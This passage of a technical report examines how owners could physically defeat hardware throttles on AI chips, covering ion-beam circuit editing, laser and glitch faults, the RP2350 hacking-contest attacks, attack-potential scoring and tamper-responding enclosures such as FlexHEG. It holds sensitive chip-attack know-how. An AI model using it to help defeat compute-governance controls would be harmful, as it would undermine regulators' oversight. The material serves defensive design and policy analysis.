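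The comparison makes the attack look easier than it is in one respect, because EAG's customers supply the layout files for their own chips, which the operator uses to steer the beam to the right place. An owner without these files has to find the circuit first. *Tamper Resistance* reports that Chinese laboratories were charging 30 cents per logic gate around 2020 to reconstruct a circuit, or $30,000 for a typical smartcard. At that rate, a licence checker of the kind Petrie proposes, with about 9,000 gates, would cost $2,700. The 80 billion transistors of an H100 correspond to about 20 billion gates, which would cost $6 billion. Work on a modern process would presumably cost more per gate, but the difference between the two totals suggests that an attacker would try to locate the throttle before paying anyone to reconstruct it. Photon emission can help, since the relevant part of the die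 emits light when the chip checks a licence.

Editing also needs a skilled operator, who must judge when the beam has reached the right layer, and even experts sometimes fail. *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance* (2011) adds that penetrating attacks leave evidence or destroy the device, which would matter to a firm that expects inspections.

### Whether the tools can edit below 7 nm

Petrie argues that the most common circuit-editing tools, which use gallium ions, are too coarse to resolve the features of chips made on processes below 7 nm. If so, the owner of a current AI chip would need rarer equipment to edit it, and circuit editing would be a threat mainly from states.

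Published work gives this claim only partial support. The paper that Petrie cites discusses the limits of ion beams on the 14 nm process, and engineers have since edited finer chips:

- In 2020 *FinFET Transistor Output Drive Performance Modification by Focused Ion Beam* described trimming away half of a driver circuit on a 12 nm chip from underneath, after which the chip's timing fault disappeared.
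- EAG reported successful edits at 7 nm in the same year.
- *Electrical characterization of circuit edit workflow using high and low energy FIB* (2022) presented an edit on a 7 nm chip with a gallium beam, working from the back. The operators used a gentler beam to expose the area and a stronger one to make the change, and test components shifted only slightly.

Part of the explanation is that wires on a chip are farther apart than its process name suggests. The closest wires on a 7 nm chip are about 40 nm apart, and wires in the upper layers are much wider. EAG Laboratories says the smallest hole its equipment could make is 100 nm across, which is too wide to reach every wire in the densest layers. But the company says an edit is possible on any process if the operator can find a place with enough clearance. The owner of a throttled chip needs only one such place along the path that carries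 the throttle's output signal.

Petrie's threshold is "below 7 nm", so successes at 7 nm do not strictly refute it. The H100 belongs to the 5 nm generation, for which there is less published evidence. *PFIB Delayering– Nanoprobing Workflow on 5nm FinFET device* (2022) discusses measuring individual transistors in a 5 nm memory array after engineers had stripped away the layers above. This method can help an attacker understand a circuit, but it would not leave a working chip to unlock.

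The tools are also improving. *Focused Ion Beam Technology Challenges for Circuit Edit* (2016), by Greenzweig, Drezner and Raveh of Intel, said that shrinking features were the main difficulty and that beams much finer than gallium beams might revive the field. Some newer instruments use helium or neon ions. Others keep the older kind of source but lower the beam's energy, which Thermo Fisher's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution* describes as necessary to avoid damaging the thin layers of modern transistors. Companies that sell editing tools and services have an interest in saying that they work. However, Haimson's *Low kV Backside Circuit Edit Workflow* presents such work at Annapurna Labs, the Amazon subsidiary that designs Amazon's AI chips. People with the relevant skills therefore already work in the industry that a throttle would regulate.

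A designer should therefore expect a well-equipped laboratory to manage a few edits on a current AI chip, and should not rely on feature size for protection. Petrie also suggests putting the security transistors right beside the logic they control, which seems more reliable because it leaves no clear space for the beam and a slip damages the chip. Petrie would also use thousands of separate locks, so that a few edits would not be enough.

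### Size, heat and wiring on the back

Small features also make optical attacks less precise. The laser spot in a fault attack is about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. *Tamper Resistance* reports that such lasers could still cause single errors on 28 nm chips, but an H100 packs 80 billion transistors into about 814 square millimetres, so the spot would cover nearly 80 on average. The attacker would usually disturb a group of transistors, and might have to search for a position where the combined error is useful.

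The die is also more than thirty times the area of the largest smartcard chips, so an attacker has much more to search. Extra metal layers on the front make little difference to an attacker working from the back. On a chip like the H100, stacked memory doesn't cover the target either, because the stacks sit beside the processor.

Connections between dies may even create a weakness. AMD sells large FPGAs made of several dies in one package, and its *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* warns that someone who takes the package apart can read the unencrypted configuration from the links between the dies. The chips' design treated these links as internal. AMD says it has a mitigation, but the designer of a throttle would do better to assume that anything crossing such a link is readable.

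Heat is a practical obstacle to optical probing, which works only while the chip is running. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and its cooler sits on the face that has to be exposed to the microscope. But secure boot happens before the chip begins heavy computation, and a licence check uses a tiny part of the die, so the owner could study both at a small fraction of full power. Heat would be a bigger problem for an attack that had to continue during normal work, such as a laser that kept a throttle open.

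The next manufacturing generations may help defenders more. Chipmakers have begun to move power wiring from the front of the die to the back, which puts metal between the attacker and the transistors. Intel has put its version into production, Samsung plans one for its 2 nm process, and TSMC plans one for the process after its 2 nm, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*. Thermo Fisher points out that grinding down the back of such a chip would destroy its power connections.

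This protection is a by-product, and the industry is working to get around it because engineers still have to find faults. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) describes a new set of methods at Intel. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) reports that another team traced a fault on a 2 nm chip from the heat its transistors gave off.

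X-rays pass through metal that blocks infrared light. In October 2026 *X‑Ray Assisted Device Alteration for 3DIC with Gate‑All‑Around Transistors* showed that a focused beam could disturb a working die even through a stack of other dies. The engineers located a defect to within a micrometre on an advanced chip with backside power. Because the effect builds up with the radiation dose and slows the circuit, it would not help an attacker skip one instruction at an exact moment. It might help an attacker permanently slow a circuit, such as the clock that a throttle uses as its reference, though nobody has published such an attack.

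### Shields, sensors and a protective die

Manufacturers have used active shields against needles and ion beams since 1995, when STMicroelectronics covered a smartcard chip with a zigzag sensor wire. If the wire was broken or shorted when the chip received power, the chip erased its keys. Attackers learned to hold the wire at the expected voltage with a needle, and manufacturers responded with several wires carrying changing signals. A FIB operator can drill between or through these wires and repair them while the power is off. Tarnovsky's success against Infineon's mesh is the best-known example. Hard coatings slow the operator down, because working faster would let electrical charge build up and damage the chip. These defenses don't stop attacks through the back of the chip, because the shield covers only the front.

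Light sensors can detect an open package or a laser fault, because the light that disturbs a transistor also produces a current in a silicon sensor. They are less useful against optical probing, which can use longer infrared wavelengths that silicon barely absorbs. Each sensor also covers only a small area, so an attacker may be able to aim elsewhere.

If the bus is encrypted, a needle picks up only ciphertext. How well this protects the data depends on the size of the encrypted blocks. The DS5002, a processor from the 1990s, encrypted its memory one byte at a time. Markus Kuhn fed it all 256 possible values at a chosen point and watched for instructions with a visible effect. This revealed enough of the encryption for him to make the chip output its whole memory. Skorobogatov used a related method against a car chip in 2017. The iPhone 5c encrypted much larger blocks, and according to *Tamper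 Resistance*, Kuhn's method would not work there. But the processor must still decrypt the data to use it, so an attacker can target the processor's registers instead, which a laser may be able to read.

In 2001 Anderson knew of no technology that would protect a smartcard from a skilled and determined attacker. By 2007 he thought an attack might take a year and more than a million dollars, and still fail. In 2019 he expected the cost of cloning a card to fall to tens of thousands of dollars, and perhaps to thousands, because test equipment had kept improving while security chips had not moved to finer manufacturing processes. AI chips move to finer processes every few years, so the cost of attacking them may not fall as fast.

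On 12 November 2026 AMD announced the first commercial product to protect the back of a large programmable chip. The Versal TR devices have a second die, filled with sensors, bonded across the whole back of the main die. According to the press release in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, the second die detects physical attacks, and the chip will not start if anyone tampers with that die or removes it. AMD has also added a detector for simultaneous glitches on two power supplies. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists the intended customers as defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology.

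The design addresses the route that researchers used against Xilinx's FPGAs, but outsiders have not been able to test it. AMD expects to send out samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028. A device will not start if it fails a check, but an attacker could try to glitch that check. AMD also designed these devices for embedded systems, which produce far less heat than a data-centre AI chip. On a chip like the H100, hundreds of watts of heat would have to pass through a protective die to reach the cooler, and AMD has not announced a version for such chips.

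## Scoring how hard an attack is, with one chip as the example

Physical attacks are hard to compare because they differ in price, skill, time and the number of chips they use up. Laboratories that certify bank cards and passports therefore give points for each kind of effort and add them up to get a total called the attack potential. A chip's resistance is determined by its lowest-scoring successful attack. The Raspberry Pi RP2350, a microcontroller that costs about a dollar, is a good example because several people have publicly broken it and described what they needed. Two of those attacks score roughly 18 and 27 points, below the 31 required for the highest rating.

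### How the points work

The method is part of the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products. The current European edition for chips is *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It follows a 2024 text of the same name from the Joint Interpretation Library, a collection of guidance that European certifiers share. ENISA says the new edition has applied since 16 December 2025.

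Evaluators score each attack twice. The first score, for identification, covers all the work of finding the attack and showing that it succeeds. Identification ends with a script that describes every step. The second score, for exploitation, covers the work of a different attacker who follows the script on another copy of the chip. The two scores correspond roughly to the fixed cost and the per-chip cost of an attack.

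| Factor | Levels | Points for finding | Points for repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour / a day / a week / a month / over a month / over four months | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 5 / 6 | 0 / 3 / 4 / 6 / 8 / 10 |
| Skill | Layman / proficient / expert / experts in several fields | 0 / 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public / restricted / sensitive / critical / critical+ | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 9 | 0 / 2 / 3 / 5 / not practical |
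| Samples used | Under 10 / under 30 / under 100 / over 100 | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Equipment | None / standard / specialised / bespoke / several bespoke | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 8 |
| Open samples | Public or not needed / restricted / sensitive / critical | 0 / 2 / 5 / 9 | Not scored |

A chip gets no rating if the total is 15 or less. A total of 16 to 20 means it resists attackers with Basic potential, 21 to 24 Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 Moderate, and 31 or more High. An attack that is "not practical" on any factor counts as High regardless of its other points. *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (iTeh Standards, 2026) describes a draft European standard that covers secure elements and similar chips at the Moderate and High levels.

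In these tables, an expert can invent an attack or adapt one to a new target. A proficient attacker can follow a procedure and adjust the settings in the way a user's manual might explain. Some instruments need an expert even when the steps are well known, and ENISA gives the FIB as an example.

The equipment classes depend mainly on each instrument's purchase price. Equipment is standard up to €10,000, specialised above that and up to €200,000, and bespoke if it is more expensive. Voltage-glitching equipment is standard, a high-end laser workstation is specialised and a high-end FIB is bespoke. If an instrument is easy to rent, the evaluator may reconsider whether it belongs in the bespoke class.

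The more closely the manufacturer guards the design information an attacker needs, the more points that knowledge earns. Points are awarded similarly for open samples, which are special chips on which a laboratory can run its own test software or switch off defences, and the same points apply to samples whose secret key the laboratory knows. These samples make an attack much easier to develop, but an outsider would have to steal them or persuade an employee to hand them over. The evaluator therefore estimates the score with and without them and normally takes the lower figure. The developer also has to consider whether a similar product on the open market could be used instead, as when NinjaLab practised on €20 smartcards before attacking Google's Titan key.

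### A key worth 26 points

In *Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust*, Thiebeauld (2015) worked through an example in which an attacker extracts a complete AES key from a secure element by statistically analyzing side-channel measurements.

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Skill | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
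| Knowledge of the design | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Samples used | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The 2025 tables give the same points for every entry, so the total is still 26. The chip would reach Moderate but miss High by five points.

The largest entry is the six points for critical knowledge, which is information that the manufacturer releases only to selected teams of its own. An attacker who didn't need it would bring the total down to 20, which is only Basic. Working without the design files would probably take longer, but the table adds at most three points for that, so the chip would still fall below Moderate. This could easily happen, since Roche found Infineon's flaw without the source code and the Tegra X2 team worked from leaked code. It would be sensible for a throttle's designer to calculate the score without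 the knowledge points.

### The RP2350 challenge

Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small low-cost computers, launched the RP2350 in August 2024. The chip has several parts a throttle would need: secure boot, fuses that hold keys and security settings, and glitch detectors. It is far simpler than an AI chip. TSMC makes it on a 40 nm process, and its die covers about 5.5 square millimetres, less than a hundredth the area of an H100 die.

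Raspberry Pi published the chip's start-up code and offered $10,000 to the first person who could read a secret number from the fuses of a locked chip. Nobody succeeded in the first month, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of 2024. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes four valid entries, each awarded the full $20,000. Hextree, which helped set up the contest, found a fifth attack while testing the chip on commission. All five attacks needed physical access to the chip.

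| Finder | What the attack did | Equipment and price (2025) | Fixed in revision A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | A voltage glitch made the chip misread its own security settings | Well under $1,000 | Yes |
| Marius Muench | A voltage glitch made the chip restart into unchecked code | Low-cost glitching equipment | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | A laser pulse made the chip check one program and run another | Home-built laser, under €1,000 | Yes |
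| IOActive | An ion beam showed which fuses were blown | About $200 an hour, or $400 to $600 with an operator | No |
| Hextree | Two electromagnetic faults left the fuse memory unlocked | Electromagnetic pulse generator | Yes |

Most of these prices come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025).

Cullen's attack exploited one of the chip's own defences. The RP2350 reads its security settings from the fuses just after it starts. To catch a disturbed power supply, it also reads a known test value and continues only if that value is correct. But when the fuse memory loses power, it can keep returning the last value read. Cullen cut the power just after the test, so the chip received the test value in place of its settings. That value happened to mean that debugging was allowed, and the debugging connection gave access to the secret. A throttle that reads its limit from fuses could avoid this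 particular failure by using a test value that means "locked" when read as a setting.

Muench found that the code that accepts a restart command was protected against glitches, but the function that carries out the restart was not, because its programmers assumed the command had already been checked. A fault in either of two instructions made the chip start a program that Muench had loaded into memory, without checking its signature. Muench called the work "a multi-month project" with many dead ends.

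Courdesses used light to avoid the glitch detectors, which required grinding away part of the package and building a laser system on a small budget. The laser pulse hit just before the signature check and made the chip examine a genuine program instead of the one it was about to run. Hextree's electromagnetic pulses also escaped the detectors because they disturbed only a small part of the chip. The company found that the detectors missed many voltage glitches too, even at their most sensitive setting, and that an attacker could measure the chip's random delays through a side channel.

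After the contest, Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well its glitch detectors worked, how hard it was to cause several faults reliably when their timing varied, and how much a laser attack cost. Designers of a throttle are likely to rely on the same assumptions Raspberry Pi started with. Muench, Cullen and colleagues published the five attacks together, with proposed defences, in *Security through Transparency* (2025).

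### Reading fuses with an ion beam

IOActive attacked the RP2350 without inducing a fault. The chip's memory uses antifuses, which start as insulators and become conductors when the chip applies a high voltage. The voltage damages a spot about a nanometre thick, too thin for an ordinary electron microscope to show. Synopsys, which designed the memory, advertised its contents as "virtually impossible to detect".

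In *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025), Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues describe an easier way to see the chip's antifuses. They stripped the chip's metal layers and scanned the antifuses with a weak ion beam, which leaves positive charge wherever it lands. A blown antifuse lets the charge drain away and looks bright, while an intact one holds the charge and looks dark. Two cells share each visible contact, so the image shows only whether at least one of them is blown. That is enough to read a key if the neighbouring cells are empty. Raspberry Pi suggests storing each bit next to its opposite, so that every pair looks the same.

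The ion-beam method was much cheaper than earlier ones. IOActive's *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025) estimates that cutting out and imaging the cells one by one would cost over half a million dollars for a 256-bit key. With the ion beam, a skilled attacker would need one or two weeks to develop the attack and then one or two days per chip. Two eight-hour days at $600 an hour would cost $9,600. The method destroys the chip, so in a throttle it threatens only the keys.

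### Revision A4 and Ledger's laser attack

In July 2025 Raspberry Pi released A4, a revised RP2350 that fixed the flaws behind four of the five attacks. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* explains that the engineers changed only some of the wiring layers, including those that hold the start-up code. The ion-beam attack remained possible because it exploits the fuse memory. The company stopped making the old version and withdrew unsold stock, but it had already sold over half a million boards in the RP2350's first year. Buyers who wanted the fixes could order the new chip, whereas the owner of a throttled AI chip would want to keep the vulnerable version.

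The company opened a second contest at the same time, for a side-channel attack on its AES software, which uses masking. Nobody had won after almost six months, and Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026) announced that the company would make the task easier by removing one of the software's defences, the randomised order of memory accesses. The lack of a winner is mildly encouraging for masking, but it is weak evidence, since the first contest had no winner after a month either.

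In September 2026 Ledger Donjon, the security team of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, broke A4 with a laser. Its researchers had permanently disabled debugging on their chip and set the glitch detectors to maximum sensitivity. Opening the package from the back broke the chip's ground connection, so they replaced it with a copper wire. They then used photon emission to locate a register that controls debugging. Laser pulses at two nearby positions set two bits in that register, and the researchers could then read a secret from the fuses.

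Raspberry Pi had protected the fuses well. The chip stores each critical setting in eight places and takes a vote, so an attacker would have to disturb several of them. But trusted software could override the debugging setting through the register, where an attacker needed to change only two bits. A throttle with an override for factory tests or repairs could have the same weakness, even if its stored limit were well protected.

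The equipment for this attack cost about $250,000, at least 250 times as much as Cullen's. That ratio doesn't measure how much harder A4 is to break, because Ledger Donjon is a professional laboratory with good instruments and nobody has shown whether a home-built laser could set the same two bits.

### Two estimated scores

The author estimated the scores below using the 2025 tables, and no certification body has approved them. They cover Muench's glitch and IOActive's fuse readout because the finders of both attacks said roughly how long the work took.

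| Factor | Muench, finding | Muench, repeating | IOActive, finding | IOActive, repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month: 5 | Under a day: 3 | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 4 |
| Skill | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Expert: 5 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples used | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
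| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Standard: 2 | Bespoke: 5 | Bespoke: 6 |
| Open samples | Not needed: 0 | Not scored | Not needed: 0 | Not scored |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 13 | 14 |

Muench's attack scores 18, which is Basic, and IOActive's scores 27, which is Moderate. Since the easiest attack decides the rating, the original chip would get no more than Basic. A4 blocks Muench's attack, so of these two only IOActive's remains. Ledger Donjon's laser attack might lower the rating again. The price bands apply to each instrument separately, so a bench worth $250,000 may contain nothing that counts as bespoke.

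The least certain figures for Muench's attack are those for repeating it. "Under a day" and "proficient" assume a good script. Published attacks are often harder to repeat than that, and Bits and Bytes Security's *Reproducing the RP2350 OTP Power Glitch Attack* (2026) describes the pitfalls another researcher met when repeating Cullen's attack. Repeating Muench's could also become easier if someone built the glitch into a modchip, an implant like the one for the Nintendo Switch. Keysight puts the usual price of a modchip at under $100. If a layman could fit one in under an hour, repeating the attack would score two points instead of seven, and the total would fall to 13, too low for any rating, even though the flaw in the chip would be the same.

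The IOActive score depends on how the evaluator treats rented equipment. A FIB is rated bespoke because of its purchase price, but an evaluator who gave more weight to university laboratories that rent one out for $200 an hour could rate it specialised, which would lower the total to 23, or Enhanced-Basic. Two weeks of development with an operator at $600 an hour would cost up to $48,000. A hobbyist with $10,000 could not afford that, but it would be a minor expense for a firm with thousands of chips to unlock.

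### Using the score for an AI chip

The method usefully scores finding an attack separately from repeating it, but adding the two scores loses much of this information. Suppose finding one attack on a throttle takes experts in several fields more than four months, critical design information, a FIB and 20 ruined chips, but a proficient technician with specialised equipment can then unlock each further chip in under an hour. This attack scores 25 for finding and 6 for repeating. A second attack takes one expert with a FIB two months to find, and repeating it takes the same expert and instrument nearly a month per chip. It scores 15 and 16. Both total 31, so a chip with either weakness could earn the highest rating, yet only the first attack would be much use to someone with ten thousand chips. A regulator should therefore ask for the two scores separately and set a minimum for the second.

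The method accounts for one danger of scale. If finding an attack reveals a secret that every chip shares, ENISA allows no points for repeating the attack. Finding the attack can earn at most 32 points, excluding any for open samples, so a chip with a shared key could reach High only if the attack was extremely demanding on almost every factor.

O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs a group of attack experts at the chip security standards body GlobalPlatform, criticises the method in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*. Evaluators apply the smartcard tables to products the tables were not designed for, O'Donoghue argues, because few accepted alternatives exist. O'Donoghue also complains that the tables barely consider attacks with several parts, such as one on a Qualcomm trusted execution environment that chained four flaws, each worth six to eight points to find. Under ENISA's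 rules, evaluators score the whole attack once and normally count only the highest level of skill. Finding an attack can therefore score at most 12 points if one expert does it with standard equipment and public information, however many flaws the attack combines. A throttle with several layers of protection might get little credit for them.

The smartcard tables also give too little weight to time. The general Common Criteria tables, which O'Donoghue compares with the smartcard version, give up to 19 points for an attack that takes over six months. The smartcard tables stop at 6 for finding an attack, so five months and two years score the same. An AI chip stays at the frontier for about three years, so the difference between those delays is most of the throttle's value. ENISA suggests three to five years as a general threshold for calling an attack impractical, but it prefers evaluators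 to set a limit for each case. A limit based on the chip's useful life would suit a throttle better.

The points for samples assume cheap chips. Nine RP2350s cost about $10 and nine AI chips cost a few hundred thousand dollars, about as much as a FIB, but neither set adds any points. The score therefore understates the difficulty for a hobbyist, who could not afford to ruin even one AI chip. This matters less for a firm that already owns thousands. The tables also add no points for the heat of a 700-watt processor or the size of its die, unless these make an attack slower or the equipment more expensive.

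Scores go out of date as equipment gets cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking* puts commercial laser stations at up to $150,000, which makes them specialised equipment. Courdesses built a laser for under €1,000, which counts as standard equipment, and this change of class takes four points off an attack's score. That could move an unchanged chip from High to Moderate. The price of memory interposers has fallen just as sharply. Thiebeauld points out that a certificate is valid only on its date of issue. EU rules on EUR-Lex now provide for re-assessment when new threats appear, and require certifiers to withdraw a certificate if the product fails. Withdrawal might stop further sales, but it would not affect the chips that owners already have.

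A more basic limit is that evaluators can score only the attacks they know about. Infineon's flawed secure elements passed about 80 evaluations, and according to the IOActive paper, at least one well-known testing firm had a policy of assuming that antifuses were safe. Evaluators also have little time. ENISA expects the tests for a new chip at the highest level to take about three person-months, while a firm could have a larger team work on a single throttle for years.

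Three person-months would cover little of a whole AI chip. Thiebeauld notes that an evaluation has to cover something small enough to be affordable, and that a certificate for part of a product does not make the whole product secure. A separate security module would be small enough, and a regulator could reasonably require 31 points for it. The certificate would not cover the connection between the module and the AI chip, or the circuit that slows the chip down. The EU has another attack-potential document for hardware devices with security boxes (European Commission, *Draft Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482*, 2025). That attack-potential document may be a better starting point if the module, the connection and the chip all sit inside one protected enclosure.

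## Defences: enclosures, many small locks and inspection

Besides strengthening single parts, designers have proposed three broader defences for AI chips. An enclosure could disable the chip when someone breaks in. Thousands of small licence checks across the die could make an attacker repeat the work thousands of times. Seals and inspections would make it hard to break into many chips unnoticed, though each chip would still be breakable. Inspections are possible now, but enclosures and distributed licence checks are still at the research stage for AI chips.

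### How an enclosure detects a break-in

A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds the chip, its memory and often the whole circuit board. An attacker would have to get through it before attaching an interposer, positioning a coil or grinding down the die, so this one barrier could block most physical attacks. Because power still enters from outside, the enclosure also needs sensors for voltage glitches.

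Enclosures usually detect a break-in with a wire mesh built into the wall, like those on smartcard chips. A circuit inside measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through the wall. Radio can also monitor the space inside the enclosure. A transmitter sends out a signal, a receiver records how it reflects, and an object that enters changes the pattern. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) points out that the developers of one such prototype had tested it only with metal probes. A glass or plastic tool would reflect radio waves less strongly and might be harder to detect.

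The wall can also generate a key. No two meshes have exactly the same electrical properties, so a device can measure its own mesh at start-up and calculate the key from the result. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function (PUF). If someone drills through the mesh while the power is off, the measurements change and the device can no longer produce the key. This method needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne describe several weaknesses. Generating the key may take seconds, while an active sensor can react in about a millisecond. The key also passes through the chip's registers, where a laser might read it unless reaching them would destroy the mesh. Losing the key stops the chip only if the chip cannot run without it. A designer could encrypt the firmware with the key, but if a single employee of the manufacturer leaked an unencrypted copy, owners might be able to revive every chip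 they had opened.

An AI chip's throttle needs a stronger response to tampering than a bank's security module does. Erasing the keys is enough for the module, but an AI chip without keys can still compute if the attacker bypasses the licence check, so the enclosure has to disable the chip before that happens. It could apply an excessive voltage to the chip from a charged capacitor, or set thousands of antifuses that block its circuits. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes tests of small explosive charges for the same purpose. At least three of the eight tests did not clearly destroy the chip, and a product would need permits, containment and approval for transport. An electrical method seems much more practical in a data centre.

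IBM's hardware security modules are the main precedent for such enclosures. Level 4 is the highest rating under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top FIPS 140 rating, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. Certified enclosures can be much larger than a plug-in card. One Private Machines product is a whole server certified to Level 4 of the older FIPS 140-2, according to HashiCorp's *Private Machines*.

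This record is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the makers publish little about their defences and few outsiders have had as much reason to attack a bank's module as an owner of thousands of AI chips would have to unlock them. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably get through the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate what attacking each further device would cost.

### Cooling, repair and loss of power

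Heat is the main difference between a bank's module and an AI chip. An H100 can give off 700 watts and Nvidia's later B200 up to 1,200. If the wall runs between the chip and its cooler, all of this heat has to pass through it. The temperature difference across the wall is

ΔT = qL / k

where q is the heat flow per square metre, L is the wall's thickness and k is how well the material conducts heat. For 700 watts from a die of 820 square millimetres, Petrie and colleagues calculated that even two centimetres of copper would add only 42 °C. With the outside of the wall at 20 °C, the die would be at 62 °C, which a chip can tolerate.

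But a solid copper wall has no sensor in it. A sensor mesh might sit in a plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick, with a conductivity of 0.3 watts per metre per degree, over a thousand times lower than copper's. By the same formula, that film would raise the chip's temperature by about 285 °C, and the chip would fail. The sensor layer over the die would have to be far thinner or conduct heat much better.

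The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure and carry the heat out through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest a sealed loop of liquid inside, which passes its heat to a second loop outside. For air cooling, they suggest metallised foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. Radio sensors could check the foam's shape.

Chip failures are easier to handle when enclosures are small. For security, nobody should open an enclosure once the manufacturer has closed it, but AI chips often fail. If 5% of chips fail each year, an enclosure around one chip has a 5% annual chance of a failure, and the owner can replace the whole unit. An enclosure around a rack of 72 chips has a 97% annual chance of at least one failure, and would lose about ten chips over three years. The manufacturer could include spares. This would be easier where all the chips connect through central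 switches than in a grid like that of Google's AI chips, where one dead chip disrupts the routes around it. A large enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but a single break-in exposes every chip inside to the attacker.

An attacker could try to disable the sensors by cutting the power, so the enclosure needs a battery. Petrie and colleagues propose disabling the chip if the battery fails too, which is the safe choice for the regulator. The owner then has to keep every battery charged in the warehouse, during shipping and through long outages. Batteries also age and tolerate a limited range of temperatures. A battery outside the enclosure would be easier to replace, and an attacker who removed it would disable the chip.

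### False alarms across 10,000 chips

A false alarm that permanently disables an AI chip costs the owner tens of thousands of dollars. Petrie and colleagues list a tolerable rate of false alarms among their requirements but don't give a number. If each enclosure had a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm each year, a firm with 10,000 separately enclosed chips would lose ten a year, worth $300,000 at $30,000 each. At one in a hundred, it would lose 100 chips a year, worth $3 million.

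Even the lower rate requires very reliable sensors. A sensor that takes a reading every millisecond takes about 32 billion readings a year, so 10,000 sensors take about 3.2 × 10¹⁴. To keep false alarms to ten a year, the chance of a false alarm on each reading must be no more than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Random noise should still be manageable, because the enclosure can be set to raise an alarm only after several abnormal readings in a row. If noise makes one reading in a million abnormal, three in a row would occur by chance once in 10¹⁸. Heat, vibration and ageing are harder to handle because they can affect many successive readings. They can also affect many chips together, so a cooling failure might set off thousands of alarms in an afternoon. A saboteur who learned to cause such alarms could destroy a data centre's chips without entering an enclosure.

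A milder first response would reduce the damage. The enclosure could stop the chip and erase its keys after a doubtful reading, and the manufacturer could then inspect the unit and install new keys. The enclosure would disable the chip permanently only after clear evidence of a break-in. But a careful attacker would try to keep every reading in the doubtful range.

### FlexHEG and its prototypes

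The most developed proposal for an AI chip enclosure, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), places a second, simpler processor inside the enclosure with the AI chip. In one version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this guarantee processor, which can block the data when a licence has expired. Its clock would sit inside the enclosure and run on the battery, so an owner could not easily tamper with it. The rules could change after the chip's sale, but only if an agreed number of governments or other parties signed the update.

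The guarantee processor would also encrypt data travelling to other chips, so that an owner could not tamper with it between enclosures. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. A more serious weakness is that, if the guarantee processor is a separate part, someone could divert AI chips before they reach the factory that encloses them and so get chips with no limits. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to design each AI chip to run only with its own guarantee processor.

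The designers have become more cautious about how a chip should respond to tampering. The 2024 design disabled the chip permanently. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) always requires the keys to be erased but makes permanent disabling optional. A throttle would need permanent disabling as well.

In August 2024 the team was building a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, without trying to meet all the security requirements. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo from the same month, predicted that a concerted effort could produce "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. Donors then committed about $4.1 million to such work, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024). Of this, $461,000 was for TamperSec,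 a start-up that develops enclosures for AI hardware, which is a small budget for a product meant to resist firms with up to $1 billion.

Results so far appear partial. One team writes in the PL Network directory that it has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, and Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power use. In April 2026, however, Ansari still classed FlexHEG among ideas that are plausible but lack working prototypes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), from the same month, lists tamper-proof enclosures among proposed solutions. Regulators therefore have no test results showing how long a finished enclosure would resist a skilled attacker.

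### Ten thousand small locks

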